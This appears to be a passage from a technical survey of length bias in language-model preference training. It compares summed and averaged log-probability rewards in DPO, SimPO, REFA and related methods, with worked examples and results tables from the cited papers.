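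These length effects are compatible with the derivation of DPO, which assumes a perfectly trained model. Such a model's log-ratios differ between two responses only if their true rewards differ, so two equally good answers would have equal log-ratios whatever their lengths. The model would depart from the reference only at tokens that affect the reward. Real training also changes habits unrelated to quality, and a habit that recurs every few words adds to the total log-ratio each time.

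The derivation also doesn't guarantee that every long finished response scores higher than every short one. For example, if preference training made the model more likely to stop early, the end token of a short answer could have a high log-ratio. On a benchmark such as RewardBench, where the responses come from other models and from people, the drift can favour either long or short responses. The Qwen chat models may have had log-ratios that favoured short answers there.

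### Thirty-two solutions to one problem

The drift can grow largest in long mathematical solutions. In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked it across 32 solutions that Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B wrote to one problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. This model had been trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which they used as the reference.

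In all 32 solutions, the running log-ratio increased with the number of tokens, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher totals. Yang and colleagues point out that wrong solutions to reasoning tasks are usually longer than correct ones. A log-ratio that rises with length would therefore tend to favour wrong solutions.

The plot shows, for one problem, that the drift can be visible in a real model. The derivation already predicted the direction, because the trained model wrote all the solutions. We can't tell from one problem how steep the rise is on others, and the plot has no correlation coefficient. We also can't tell how often a long wrong solution outscores a short correct one, which is what matters to someone using the log-ratio to choose between answers. The result doesn't carry over to responses by other models, or to chat answers of a few dozen tokens.

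Yang and colleagues' own method avoids the accumulation by using a single token. At the end of a solution, they measure the probability the model assigns to one token that never appears in ordinary text. They train the model so that this token's log-ratio, times 0.1, is close to 1 after a correct solution and 0 after a wrong one. The reference model's log-probability for the token is nearly the same after every solution, about −23 for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, so they replace it with a constant and don't have to run the reference model.

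The evaluation uses an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on wrong ones. A model trained with the method from Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 79.6 on five mathematics benchmarks. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 49.2 when prompted to check its own solutions. The method requires training problems with known answers, and its F1 score during training was only 65 to 70 on more general reasoning questions.

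### DPO models that wrote twice as much as their data

A length bias in a reward does more harm if a model learns to exploit it. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this exploitation in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a collection of human-rated summaries of Reddit posts.

The chosen responses in these datasets were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 versus 75.7 tokens on HH-RLHF and 37.9 versus 35.2 on TL;DR. Yet the DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$, which let a model move further from the reference, led to longer answers.

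Park and colleagues then measured how closely the log-ratio reward followed length. They found little or no correlation on the responses in the preference data. But on answers the DPO models wrote themselves, length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in the reward, a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68.

They interpret this as an out-of-distribution failure, in which the reward becomes unreliable on answers unlike the training data and the model exploits it. The KL derivation suggests an additional explanation, that a trained model's own text should have a positive drift even if it resembles the training data, while text by other writers can drift either way or hardly at all. Separating the two explanations would require the model's own answers at ordinary lengths. The percentages are also hard to interpret if the regression pooled answers to different prompts, because log-ratios are comparable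 only within a prompt.

Their remedy was to charge the model for length. They subtracted $\alpha$ times the number of tokens from the reward and repeated the derivation of DPO. If $\Delta$ is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, and $n_c$ and $n_r$ are the two lengths, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta + \alpha (n_c - n_r)\big)$$

Despite its plus sign, the extra term discourages long responses, because it makes training rely more on pairs in which people preferred the shorter response. When the chosen response is longer, the term already accounts for part of the human preference, so the model has less left to learn from that pair. At the start of training, when $\Delta$ is 0, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.50. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the new loss gives a pair a weight of 0.40 if the chosen response is 40 tokens longer and 0.60 if it is 40 tokens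 shorter.

The regularized models' answers were only a little longer than those of the model before preference training. GPT-4 was used to compare the answers with the chosen responses in the data. At the same $\beta$, regularization did not significantly change the win rate. This is encouraging because the regularized models' answers were shorter, and GPT-4's judgments tend to favor long answers. The gain was clearest between models with equal average lengths, where regularized models with a small $\beta$ had higher win rates than ordinary DPO models with $\beta = 0.5$, by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on TL;DR.

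On HH-RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the answer length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, and further training only made the answers longer and moved the model further from the reference model. The regularized run improved steadily over two full passes and ended with a higher win rate and answers about half as long.

The regularized models' rewards still rose with the length of their own answers. The KL divergence is positive for any model that differs from its reference, so changing the loss may reduce this drift without eliminating it. These experiments used one small model and short texts, and are now mainly of historical interest. More recent training code often handles length by averaging over tokens.

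### Averaging the log-ratio

The averaged log-ratio divides the whole difference by the number of response tokens $n$:

$$\frac{\beta}{n} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

After length normalization, a constant drift of 0.02 per token gives 0.02 at any length before multiplication by $\beta$, so the length effect in the opening example disappears. Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, part of the documentation for its open-instruct training code, lists a length-normalized loss as the default. The code still uses a reference model, whose log-probabilities it computes and stores first. Ai2 refers readers to the SimPO paper for details of the loss, although SimPO itself trains without a reference model.

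Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, used the averaged log-ratio to train a mathematics model with a billion parameters. They explain that the reward margin in ordinary DPO grows with the number of tokens, so when two responses differ in length, the margin partly reflects that difference. They set $\beta$ to 5, but averaging divides this by the response length $n$. Each token's log-ratio is therefore multiplied by $5/n$, which is 0.05 for a 100-token response and 0.00025 for a 20,000-token response.

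The model's answers grew longer despite the averaging. The table shows the mean response length before and after the DPO stage on three of the seven benchmarks, and the change in accuracy under two limits on the combined length of prompt and response.

| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Change in accuracy, limit of about 65,000 tokens | Change in accuracy, limit of about 131,000 tokens |
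|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 24,219 | 32,800 | +1.9 | +9.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 39,323 | 49,517 | −4.9 | +6.6 |
| ArXivMath May 2026 | 40,908 | 65,128 | −4.7 | +4.2 |

Length rose by 19 to 59% across all seven benchmarks. Accuracy also rose on all seven under the larger length limit but fell on four under the smaller one, presumably because more solutions reached the limit before finishing.

The extra length was therefore useful where the model had room for it, and it isn't by itself evidence of a length bias. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen solutions in the training pairs and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones, so the longer answers may reflect what the better solutions looked like. Prignano and colleagues did not train a second model with the summed log-ratio for comparison, so we can't tell whether averaging limited the growth in length.

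### Signals in the opening tokens

Averaging is neutral only if the log-ratio per token stays about the same throughout a response. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that it doesn't. They measured the KL divergence between a DPO-trained Llama 3 model and its reference at each position, using text generated for 1,000 instructions. The divergence was high in the first tokens and much lower later.

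To see how this affects the two scores, suppose the expected log-ratio is 0.1 for each of the first 50 tokens and 0.005 for each one after that:

| Tokens | Summed log-ratio | Averaged log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 9.75 | 0.010 |

The sum favours the long response and the average favours the short one, which is the reverse of the usual pattern for reference-free scores. Someone who switches from plain log-probabilities to log-ratios may therefore have to look for the opposite bias.

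Averaging can also dilute information about quality. Suppose the first 50 tokens of a good 500-token answer contribute 5 to its log-ratio and the rest contribute nothing, while a poor 100-token answer has a log-ratio of 2, all from its opening. The sums rank the answers correctly, but the averages are 0.01 and 0.02, so the poor answer scores higher. The model trained on preferences and the reference model agree about the good answer's last 450 tokens, which lowers its average.

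Qi and colleagues tested truncation, so the dilution is an inference from their results. They kept only the first part of each response in several preference datasets and trained new models on what remained. For reward models, they measured accuracy on RewardBench. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with DPO, they used a win rate corrected for length, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Part of each response kept | Reward model accuracy, Skywork data | Reward model accuracy, RLHFlow data | DPO win rate, Skywork data |
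|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9 | 66.0 | 24.9 |
| First 50% | 75.9 | 72.2 | 25.2 |
| First 40% | 76.4 | 69.7 | 24.9 |
| First 33% | 70.0 | 62.4 | 23.5 |
| First 25% | 69.9 | 55.6 | 21.1 |

Training on half of each response matched or beat training on the whole response. When trained on a quarter, the DPO model did slightly worse than the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had a win rate of 21.5.

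Cutting the same percentage of tokens from both responses preserves the ratio of their lengths, so a model that had learned to prefer longer responses could still use that cue. Good results on truncated data therefore don't prove that the opening words alone carry the signal. The KL measurements don't have this problem. In another test, the DPO model wrote the beginning of each answer and the reference model wrote the rest. For a given divergence from the reference model, this earned higher rewards than mixing the two models' probabilities at every token, which also suggests that preference training matters most at the start.

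When Qi and colleagues used the log-ratio to predict which response in a pair was the chosen one, its accuracy was already high for the opening part and still rose as more text was included. Ignoring later tokens completely would lose some information and could miss mistakes near the end of a long solution.

### Choosing training data without normalization

Some uses of the log-ratio may not need a length correction. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used it to pick training data. They computed the chosen response's log-ratio reward minus the rejected one's for every pair in four datasets and kept the tenth of the pairs with the lowest values, on the theory that these are the hardest and teach the most. They then trained reward models and DPO models on the selected pairs, and compared them with models trained on a random tenth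 or on everything:

| Dataset | Reward model accuracy: selected / random / all | DPO win rate, corrected for length: selected / random / all |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 / 68.8 / 70.1 | 17.9 / 16.6 / 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 / 71.9 / 78.1 | 20.6 / 19.6 / 18.1 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 / 73.9 / 75.6 | 19.9 / 18.6 / 18.7 |
| UltraFeedback | see below | 18.4 / 17.5 / 18.4 |

The selected tenth beat the random tenth in every comparison in the table, and in DPO training it did about as well as the full dataset or better. Qi and colleagues report that the method remains effective without length normalization and that further experiments rule out length alone as the explanation for its success.

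The table omits the reward model accuracies for UltraFeedback because they can't all be right. The five figures for the selected tenth, one for each RewardBench section and one for the total, match to four decimal places those that *Shallow Preference Signals* gives for UltraFeedback responses cut to half their length. The five for the random tenth match those for responses cut to a third. These are different experiments, so at least one of the two papers, which share Xuan Qi as first author, probably contains a copying error. The other reward model results in both papers therefore warrant some caution.

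If the finding holds, it shows only that normalization isn't necessary for this purpose, not that summing works better. Length might matter less here for two reasons. First, the responses come from existing datasets, and Park and colleagues found little correlation between log-ratio and length on such responses. Second, the selected pairs keep their original labels, so a length bias can change which pairs the new model is trained on, but it can't turn a worse response into the chosen one, as it can when the log-ratio itself decides which answer is better.

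## Training language models on reference-free scores

A length bias in a score causes some wrong rankings of finished responses. If a model is trained to raise that score, the bias also changes what the model writes. The summed score favours short responses, yet models trained on it tend to write long ones.

Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and both have an average log-probability of −1.0 per token. The sums are −200 and −100. If training only raises the probability of the chosen response, it has to bring that response's average above −0.5 to put it ahead. If the chosen response is the shorter one, it starts 100 ahead, and the pair has almost no effect on training. Training on sums therefore changes the model most on pairs where the longer response was chosen, and it makes the tokens of long responses much more probable. With averaged scores, the two responses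 start equal whichever is longer.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) describes this overcompensation and warns that it can make a model's text degenerate. Its training method uses the averaged score and no reference model.

### SimPO's reward and loss

SimPO's reward is the averaged score times a constant:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The loss has the same form as DPO's, apart from a target margin $\gamma$:

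$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

With the margin, a correct ranking isn't enough for a low loss. Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.6$ for one of their Mistral models. With these values, if the chosen response averages −0.8 per token and the rejected one −1.0, the loss is 1.46, compared with 0.51 without a margin. The averages have to differ by 0.8 before the loss falls to 0.69, where DPO's loss starts. With that difference, the typical token of the chosen response is 2.2 times as probable as that of the rejected one. For another Mistral model, the best values were $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, which require a difference of only 0.12 for the same loss, so the right margin varies a lot between models.

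### Does the average guide generation?

Meng and colleagues argue that a reward should match the quantity that guides generation, which they take to be approximately the average log-probability. DPO's reward, a log-ratio, does not match it. They found that after DPO training, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that the log-ratio ranked correctly. SimPO removes this mismatch by using the average log-probability as its reward.

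This is a better argument for dropping the reference model than for dividing by length. When a model samples its answer, the probability of a given response depends on the sum of the token log-probabilities, not their average. Meng and colleagues sampled the answers for one of their main benchmarks and used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, for another. Neither method computes an average over the response, although some forms of beam search rank candidates by their average log-probability. The case for averaging therefore has to rest mainly on how well it works.

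*The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (Malladi, 2024) gives another justification, for datasets in which a language model chose the preferred responses. Such labellers tend to favour long answers. Malladi assumes that the labeller's reward is the response length times an underlying quality per token. Setting the trained model's average log-probability equal to that quality then gives a loss like SimPO's, but without the margin.

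Dividing by length doesn't correct the labels, though. Suppose a 300-token answer has a quality of 0.010 per token and a 200-token answer has 0.012. Their total rewards are 3.0 and 2.4, so the labeller picks the longer answer, and training then raises that answer's average log-probability although its quality per token is lower. Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy and says she worked backwards from length normalization to find a reason for it.

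### What happened without length normalization

Meng and colleagues tested the two parts of the method by removing them one at a time. The table shows win rates (%) on two benchmarks with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general questions, and its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions and no such adjustment.

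| | Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO, no margin | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| SimPO, no division by length | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |

Removing the division by length hurt performance the most, and the resulting models wrote long, repetitive text. Dividing by length shortened the answers by up to 25% in most cases and raised the win rates.

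Some of the fall could come from the scale of the reward. A $\beta$ of 2 suits averages, which differ by fractions, but sums can differ by a hundred or more. Scale is less likely to explain all of the fall, because CPO, an older method that also compares sums, gave similar results. Meng and colleagues tuned CPO separately, with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and its answers were still about 50% longer than SimPO's on average.

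On responses outside the training data, the rank correlation between a response's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 after training on summed log-probabilities, 0.59 after DPO and 0.34 after SimPO. The starting model had about the same correlation as the SimPO model, so SimPO seems to have left an existing tendency in place. Some correlation is expected because averaging spreads the low log-probability of an unlikely opening over more tokens in a long response.

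These correlations don't predict how long a model's own answers will be. SimPO's answers were up to 26% longer than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2, despite its weaker correlation.

### RRHF, CPO and ORPO

Several other methods also train without a reference model. They differ in whether they compare sums or averages, and in what else the loss contains:

| Method | Reference model? | Quantity compared | Other part of the loss |
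|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Summed log-ratio | None |
| RRHF | No | Averaged score | Raises the chosen response's summed score |
| CPO | No | Summed score | Raises the chosen response's summed score |
| ORPO | No | Averaged score, converted to odds | Raises the chosen response's averaged score |
| SimPO | No | Averaged score | Target margin |

Averaging log-probabilities without a reference model wasn't enough to beat DPO on Mistral-Base. RRHF and ORPO, which both average, had length-controlled win rates of 11.6% and 14.7%, compared with DPO's 15.1%. CPO, which sums log-probabilities, had 9.8%.

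The extra term that directly raises the chosen response's probability may also help preserve mathematical ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-Instruct's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 50.7% after SimPO and 49.8% after DPO, but only to 67.4% after CPO and 64.6% after ORPO. Meng and colleagues suggest that this term is largely why ORPO preserved mathematical ability. But the term does not always prevent a large drop. Mistral-Base's accuracy fell from 28.1% to 4.8% after RRHF, which also includes it.

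### How later comparisons judged SimPO

In September 2024, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained with SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2. It was also the highest-ranked model under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers. Those scores are now out of date, but comparisons between training methods on the same starting model are still useful.

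Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, compared SimPO with a dozen other methods in four settings. SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 4 to 7 points higher than DPO's in every setting. In one setting, two newer methods scored 52.4 and 52.3, higher than SimPO's 50.7. Jang and colleagues also found SimPO's results highly sensitive to $\gamma$, so its advantage depends on developers retuning $\gamma$ for each model.

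Their own method, IRPO, replaces the fixed margin with one that a second trained model estimates for each pair. They tested it with summed log-probabilities and with length-normalized (averaged) ones. On Llama-3-Instruct, the summed version had a raw win rate of 45.3 and a length-controlled win rate of 40.0, while the averaged version had 35.2 and 41.3. In all four settings, the summed version's raw win rate was higher than its length-controlled one, which suggests that its answers were long. But the model didn't collapse, so summing can work reasonably well if something else in the loss compensates.

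*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) confirms SimPO's lead over DPO for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For OLMo-7B-SFT, a weaker starting model, DPO did better, with a length-controlled win rate of 9.0 against SimPO's 5.2. SimPO worked best on OLMo with the smallest learning rate, margin and $\beta$ tested, the settings that changed the model least.

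### The truncation shortcut

Averaging fixes the problem with sums but may cause another. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, argue that a model can satisfy a length-normalized loss by cutting bad responses short, without learning what is wrong with them. They call this the URSLA shortcut, after a conjecture named "Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion". The argument has four steps:

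1. For some coherent responses, the average log-probability per token rises as the response gets longer.
2. A loss such as SimPO's falls when the rejected response's averaged score falls.
3. Shortening the rejected response lowers its averaged score.
4. Training therefore has an incentive to shorten rejected responses, whatever they contain.

The first step is well supported for ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues plot the average for two base models on UltraFeedback, and it improves with length for both. In an earlier version of the paper, they say the pattern may fail for complex reasoning, adversarial inputs or a change of subject area.

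The last step of the proof is weaker because it relies on how the loss would change if the rejected response became shorter. In ordinary preference training, that response is a stored text of fixed length, and training can only change the probabilities of tokens. If the program counts the end token, training even makes the model less likely to stop where the rejected response stopped.

Training can also truncate responses indirectly. When it lowers the probability of a rejected response's next word, that probability moves to other tokens, which may include the end token. Suppose that at each paragraph break the model continues with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1. It then gets past five breaks 59% of the time. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, that falls to 33%. A small shift at each break could therefore shorten answers noticeably, but the loss doesn't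 guarantee that the end token gains more than any other token.

The shortcut is more plausible when a model trains in rounds on its own answers. If the model ends its answers earlier after one round, the rejected responses in the next round are shorter.

### Controlling the end token

REFA adds a penalty on stopping early:

$$\lambda \sum_{y} P(\text{end token at } |y|) \cdot \max(0,\; T - |y|)$$

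The sum runs over all the stored responses to a prompt, and $T$ is the length of the longest. Suppose one response has 300 tokens, another has 100, and the model ends each with probability 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.00005$, the penalty is 0.009 for the shorter response and zero for the longer one. Training can reduce this penalty only by making the model less likely to stop where the shorter response stops.

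The rest of the loss compares a set of good responses with a set of bad ones, using $\beta$ times the averaged score, $s(y)$:

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{\text{good}} e^{s(y)}}{\sum_{\text{good}} e^{s(y)} + \gamma \sum_{\text{bad}} e^{s(y)}}$$

With one response in each set, this loss reduces to SimPO's with a margin of $\log \gamma$, so REFA is close to SimPO with more responses per prompt and a control on the end token.

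The penalty poorly targets the shortcut. It applies to the end token only where the stored response ends, whereas truncation would mean stopping before that point. It also discourages the model from ending good short responses, so in effect it encourages longer answers in general.

The experiments are consistent with that reading. Gupta and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on Mistral-Base, and the average answer grew longer as $\lambda$ increased. Moderate values improved the win rates, with the best overall results around 0.00005. At 0.0005 the answers were much longer and, according to the earlier version of *REFA*, the win rates deteriorated sharply. Some extra length therefore helped this model, but the main experiments don't establish that SimPO had been truncating bad responses, because they measure output length and win rates, not where the model would stop in a rejected response.

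On Mistral-Base, the main version of REFA had a length-controlled win rate of 22.8%, against 21.5% for SimPO, and a version that also weights responses by their ratings had 24.6%. But REFA used sets of rated responses while SimPO used single pairs, so the gain may have nothing to do with the end token.

On Llama-3-Instruct, REFA led SimPO by a larger margin, 49.7 to 44.7, but the training labels also differed. Gupta and colleagues took the SimPO result from Meng and colleagues, who had ranked the training responses with PairRM. PairRM is a weaker labeller than the Skywork reward model used for REFA. When Jang and colleagues switched SimPO to data labelled by a stronger reward model, its win rate rose from 43.5 to 50.7. Better labels could therefore account for the entire gap between REFA and SimPO.

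REFA achieved its highest score, a raw win rate of 60.3% for Llama-3-Instruct, after three rounds of training on new answers. Its length-controlled win rate was 52.2%. The baseline, SPPO, had a raw win rate of 39.9% and a length-controlled win rate of 38.8%.

Gupta and colleagues tried two other controls. One raises the end token's probability at each response's natural end, which shortens answers. The other penalizes stopping before a chosen budget and rewards stopping after it. For budgets from 128 to 512 tokens, average length moved towards the budget as this control became stronger, although quality fell when it was too strict. So the end token is a practical way to control length, whether or not the truncation shortcut exists.

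### Did SimPO's answers get shorter?

If the shortcut had a strong effect on ordinary answers, SimPO should have made them shorter. Meng and colleagues' measurements mostly point the other way:

- SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2 in three of four settings. In the fourth, Llama-3-Instruct, they were less than 1% shorter.
- Compared with the same Llama model before preference training, SimPO's answers were about 4% shorter.
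- The Gemma 2 model's answers became about 17% longer with SimPO.

Gupta and colleagues show that SimPO produces shorter answers than REFA and InfoNCA, a method that compares several responses at once. That comparison provides little evidence about truncation, because REFA's penalty is designed to lengthen answers.

The averages don't rule out the shortcut, because a model could learn to end bad answers early and still write longer good ones. The same reasoning implies an incentive to lengthen chosen responses, since longer responses tend to have a higher average log-probability. The two effects could cancel out in the overall length. A direct test would measure the end token's probability at every position of unseen chosen and rejected responses, before and after SimPO training. A rise mainly in the middle of the rejected responses would be good evidence for the shortcut.

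### Keeping the total probability steady

DPO and SimPO share another problem. Their losses depend only on the difference between two rewards, so the loss can fall even when both responses become less probable. Suppose the chosen response's average log-probability falls from −0.8 to −1.3 and the rejected one's from −1.0 to −2.0. The difference grows from 0.2 to 0.7, which lowers the loss, but the model is now less likely to write the answer that people preferred. The lost probability goes to responses that aren't in the training data, which may be worse. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

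Im and colleagues add a penalty to keep the pair's total close to its starting value:

$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi(y_c \mid x) + \bar\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. In the example, the total falls from 0.82 to 0.41, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.048. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's.

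Length normalization makes the penalty manageable, because the probabilities of whole responses are tiny and depend heavily on length. But it also weakens the justification for the penalty, because the geometric means of all possible responses don't add up to 1. Holding the total for two responses steady therefore doesn't ensure that the rest keep their combined probability.

The penalty also reintroduces the reference model, so the loss in N-SimPO, the version for SimPO, is no longer reference-free, although the reward still is.

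Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. Each cell below gives the figure for the original method first, then the figure for the version with the penalty. The last two columns give the average change, in percentage points, from the starting model on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | DPO / N-DPO, length-controlled win rate | SimPO / N-SimPO, length-controlled win rate | DPO / N-DPO, general tests | SimPO / N-SimPO, general tests |
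|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7 / 25.5 | 26.3 / 26.1 | −2.8 / −1.0 | −3.3 / −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 / 25.0 | 26.7 / 25.5 | −3.3 / +3.0 | +1.1 / +3.7 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0 / 9.9 | 5.2 / 8.7 | −1.6 / +0.7 | −0.7 / −4.8 |

N-DPO beat DPO in every comparison. The gain on Llama was about 15%, smaller than the "> 20%" in the paper's abstract. With SimPO, the penalty made almost no difference on Mistral, and on each of the other two models it improved one measure and worsened the other.

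N-DPO also divides its rewards by length, which DPO doesn't, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. In a further test, Im and colleagues compared length-normalized DPO with and without the penalty, and the penalty added a modest but consistent 0.7 to 1.9 points.

They also found that a few tokens account for much of the displacement. After DPO training on Llama, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. Dividing by length reduces such a token's influence on the reward but doesn't make its log-ratio less extreme. Their penalty acts most strongly on very improbable tokens, and the lowest log-ratios moved closer to zero with N-DPO.

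### Why a good training objective can be a poor judge

A model trained with SimPO can also score other people's answers, using the same averaged log-probability. One might expect a better writer to be a better judge, but the evidence for this is weak. Im and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy (%) with length-normalized rewards on unseen pairs from UltraFeedback, the training dataset, and on two datasets that the models hadn't trained on:

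| Model | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 80.7 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Mistral, SimPO | 82.1 | 57.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama, DPO | 74.7 | 59.6 | 68.2 |
| Llama, SimPO | 76.2 | 57.0 | 67.2 |
| OLMo, DPO | 71.1 | 53.3 | 64.1 |
| OLMo, SimPO | 60.2 | 55.5 | 53.7 |

For Mistral and Llama, SimPO's accuracy was 76 to 82% on UltraFeedback but only about 57% on HH-RLHF. The Llama model trained with SimPO wrote better answers than the one trained with DPO, with a length-controlled win rate 5 points higher, but it judged answers less accurately on both unfamiliar datasets.

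The two jobs require different things of the score. A model writes only text to which it assigns fairly high probability, so to improve its answers, training mostly has to rank the responses it might produce. In Meng and colleagues' Instruct settings, the starting model had written both responses in every training pair. Neither had an advantage because of how familiar its style was, so the difference in score could reflect quality more directly.

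A judge also has to compare answers written by others. The averaged score still reflects the starting model's habits, and training may not outweigh them, so a correct answer in an unusual style can score lower than a wrong one in a familiar style. This error would hardly affect the model's own writing, because the model rarely uses unusual styles.

The training data can also leave gaps in what a model learns to score. UltraFeedback mainly rewards helpfulness, and Meng and colleagues say that SimPO doesn't explicitly consider safety or honesty. A model trained on few comparisons between a refusal and a harmful answer has little basis for scoring them correctly.

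Higher pairwise accuracy does not always mean better writing. When Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's margin $\gamma$, accuracy on unseen pairs kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Large margins also made the chosen responses less probable. A developer who picked $\gamma$ by pairwise accuracy alone would choose a value that is too high.

RewardBench's reference-free results came from DPO models, whose training raised the log-ratio rather than the plain log-probability. Scoring a SimPO model by its averaged log-probability would be a fairer test, because SimPO training raises that quantity. The HH-RLHF results suggest that the model could still do badly on pairs unlike its training data.

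## Corrections for length and tests of whether they work

A common compromise between summing and averaging divides the response log-probability by a power of the length:

$$s_\alpha(y) = \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)}{n^{\alpha}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the summed score, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the averaged score. One might look for an exponent between 0 and 1 that favours neither short nor long responses.

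### Fractional exponents

In the opening-cost model, where a response of $n$ tokens costs $a + bn$ whatever its quality, no such exponent exists. The score is $-(a + bn)/n^{\alpha}$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the length that scores highest:

$$n^* = \frac{\alpha a}{b(1 - \alpha)}$$

With $a = 6$ and $b = 0.5$, this is 12 tokens at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 108 tokens at $\alpha = 0.9$.

| Tokens | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
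|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −11 | −3.48 | −1.38 | −1.10 |
| 100 | −56 | −5.60 | −0.89 | −0.56 |
| 400 | −206 | −10.30 | −0.94 | −0.515 |
| 1,000 | −506 | −16.00 | −1.01 | −0.506 |

An intermediate exponent therefore favours one length and penalises responses that are shorter or longer. That length is very sensitive to the exponent near 1, rising to 388 tokens at $\alpha = 0.97$ and to 1,188 at $\alpha = 0.99$.

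The remaining bias can still be small over a limited range of lengths. With $\alpha = 0.94$, responses of 100 and 400 tokens score the same, and a 200-token response scores only about 1% better. But finding that exponent requires knowing $a$ and $b$, which depend on the model and the kind of text.

The usual solution is to try several exponents on labelled pairs and keep the most accurate one. In the earlier pair, response A has 20 tokens and a sum of −20, and response B has 100 tokens and a sum of −60. A scores higher when the exponent is below 0.68, and B scores higher when it is above. If the labels mostly favour long answers, tuning will raise the exponent until B scores higher in pairs like this one, whether or not B is better.

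### Tokens that decide nothing

*LBR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested length division in product recommendation. Its language model reads the titles of products a customer has chosen and writes the title of the next one. At each step, the program allows only tokens that continue some title in the catalogue.

To measure the bias, they sorted titles by length into five groups, each containing a fifth of the customers' actual choices in the test data. Summed scores recommended short titles far too often, and standard length normalization recommended long ones too often. On the toy and office-product data, accuracy was highest with $\alpha$ near 0 and fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose. The most accurate exponent therefore left a strong bias towards short titles, so accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a correction has removed length bias.

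Li and colleagues blame the assumption that all tokens are equally informative. Once the first words of a long title have narrowed the catalogue to one product, the model can predict the remaining tokens almost perfectly. These tokens add hardly anything to the cost, but averaging counts each of them in full. The proposed score weights each token by the number of bits needed to choose among the valid options at that step:

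$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_k \mu_k \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\sum_k \mu_k}, \qquad \mu_k = \log_2 |V_k|$$

where $V_k$ is the set of valid tokens at step $k$. Suppose two titles both begin with a choice among 1,024 tokens (10 bits) and then a choice among 16 (4 bits). The short title ends there, while the long one has four more tokens with only one valid option each (0 bits):

| | Log-probabilities | Sum | Average | Weighted score |
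|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short title | −3.0, −1.0 | −4.0 | −2.00 | −2.43 |
| Long title | −3.5, −1.2, then four of −0.05 | −4.9 | −0.82 | −2.84 |

The short title was the better match at both real choices. The average ranks the long title higher because it also counts four tokens that involved no real choice, which the weighted score ignores.

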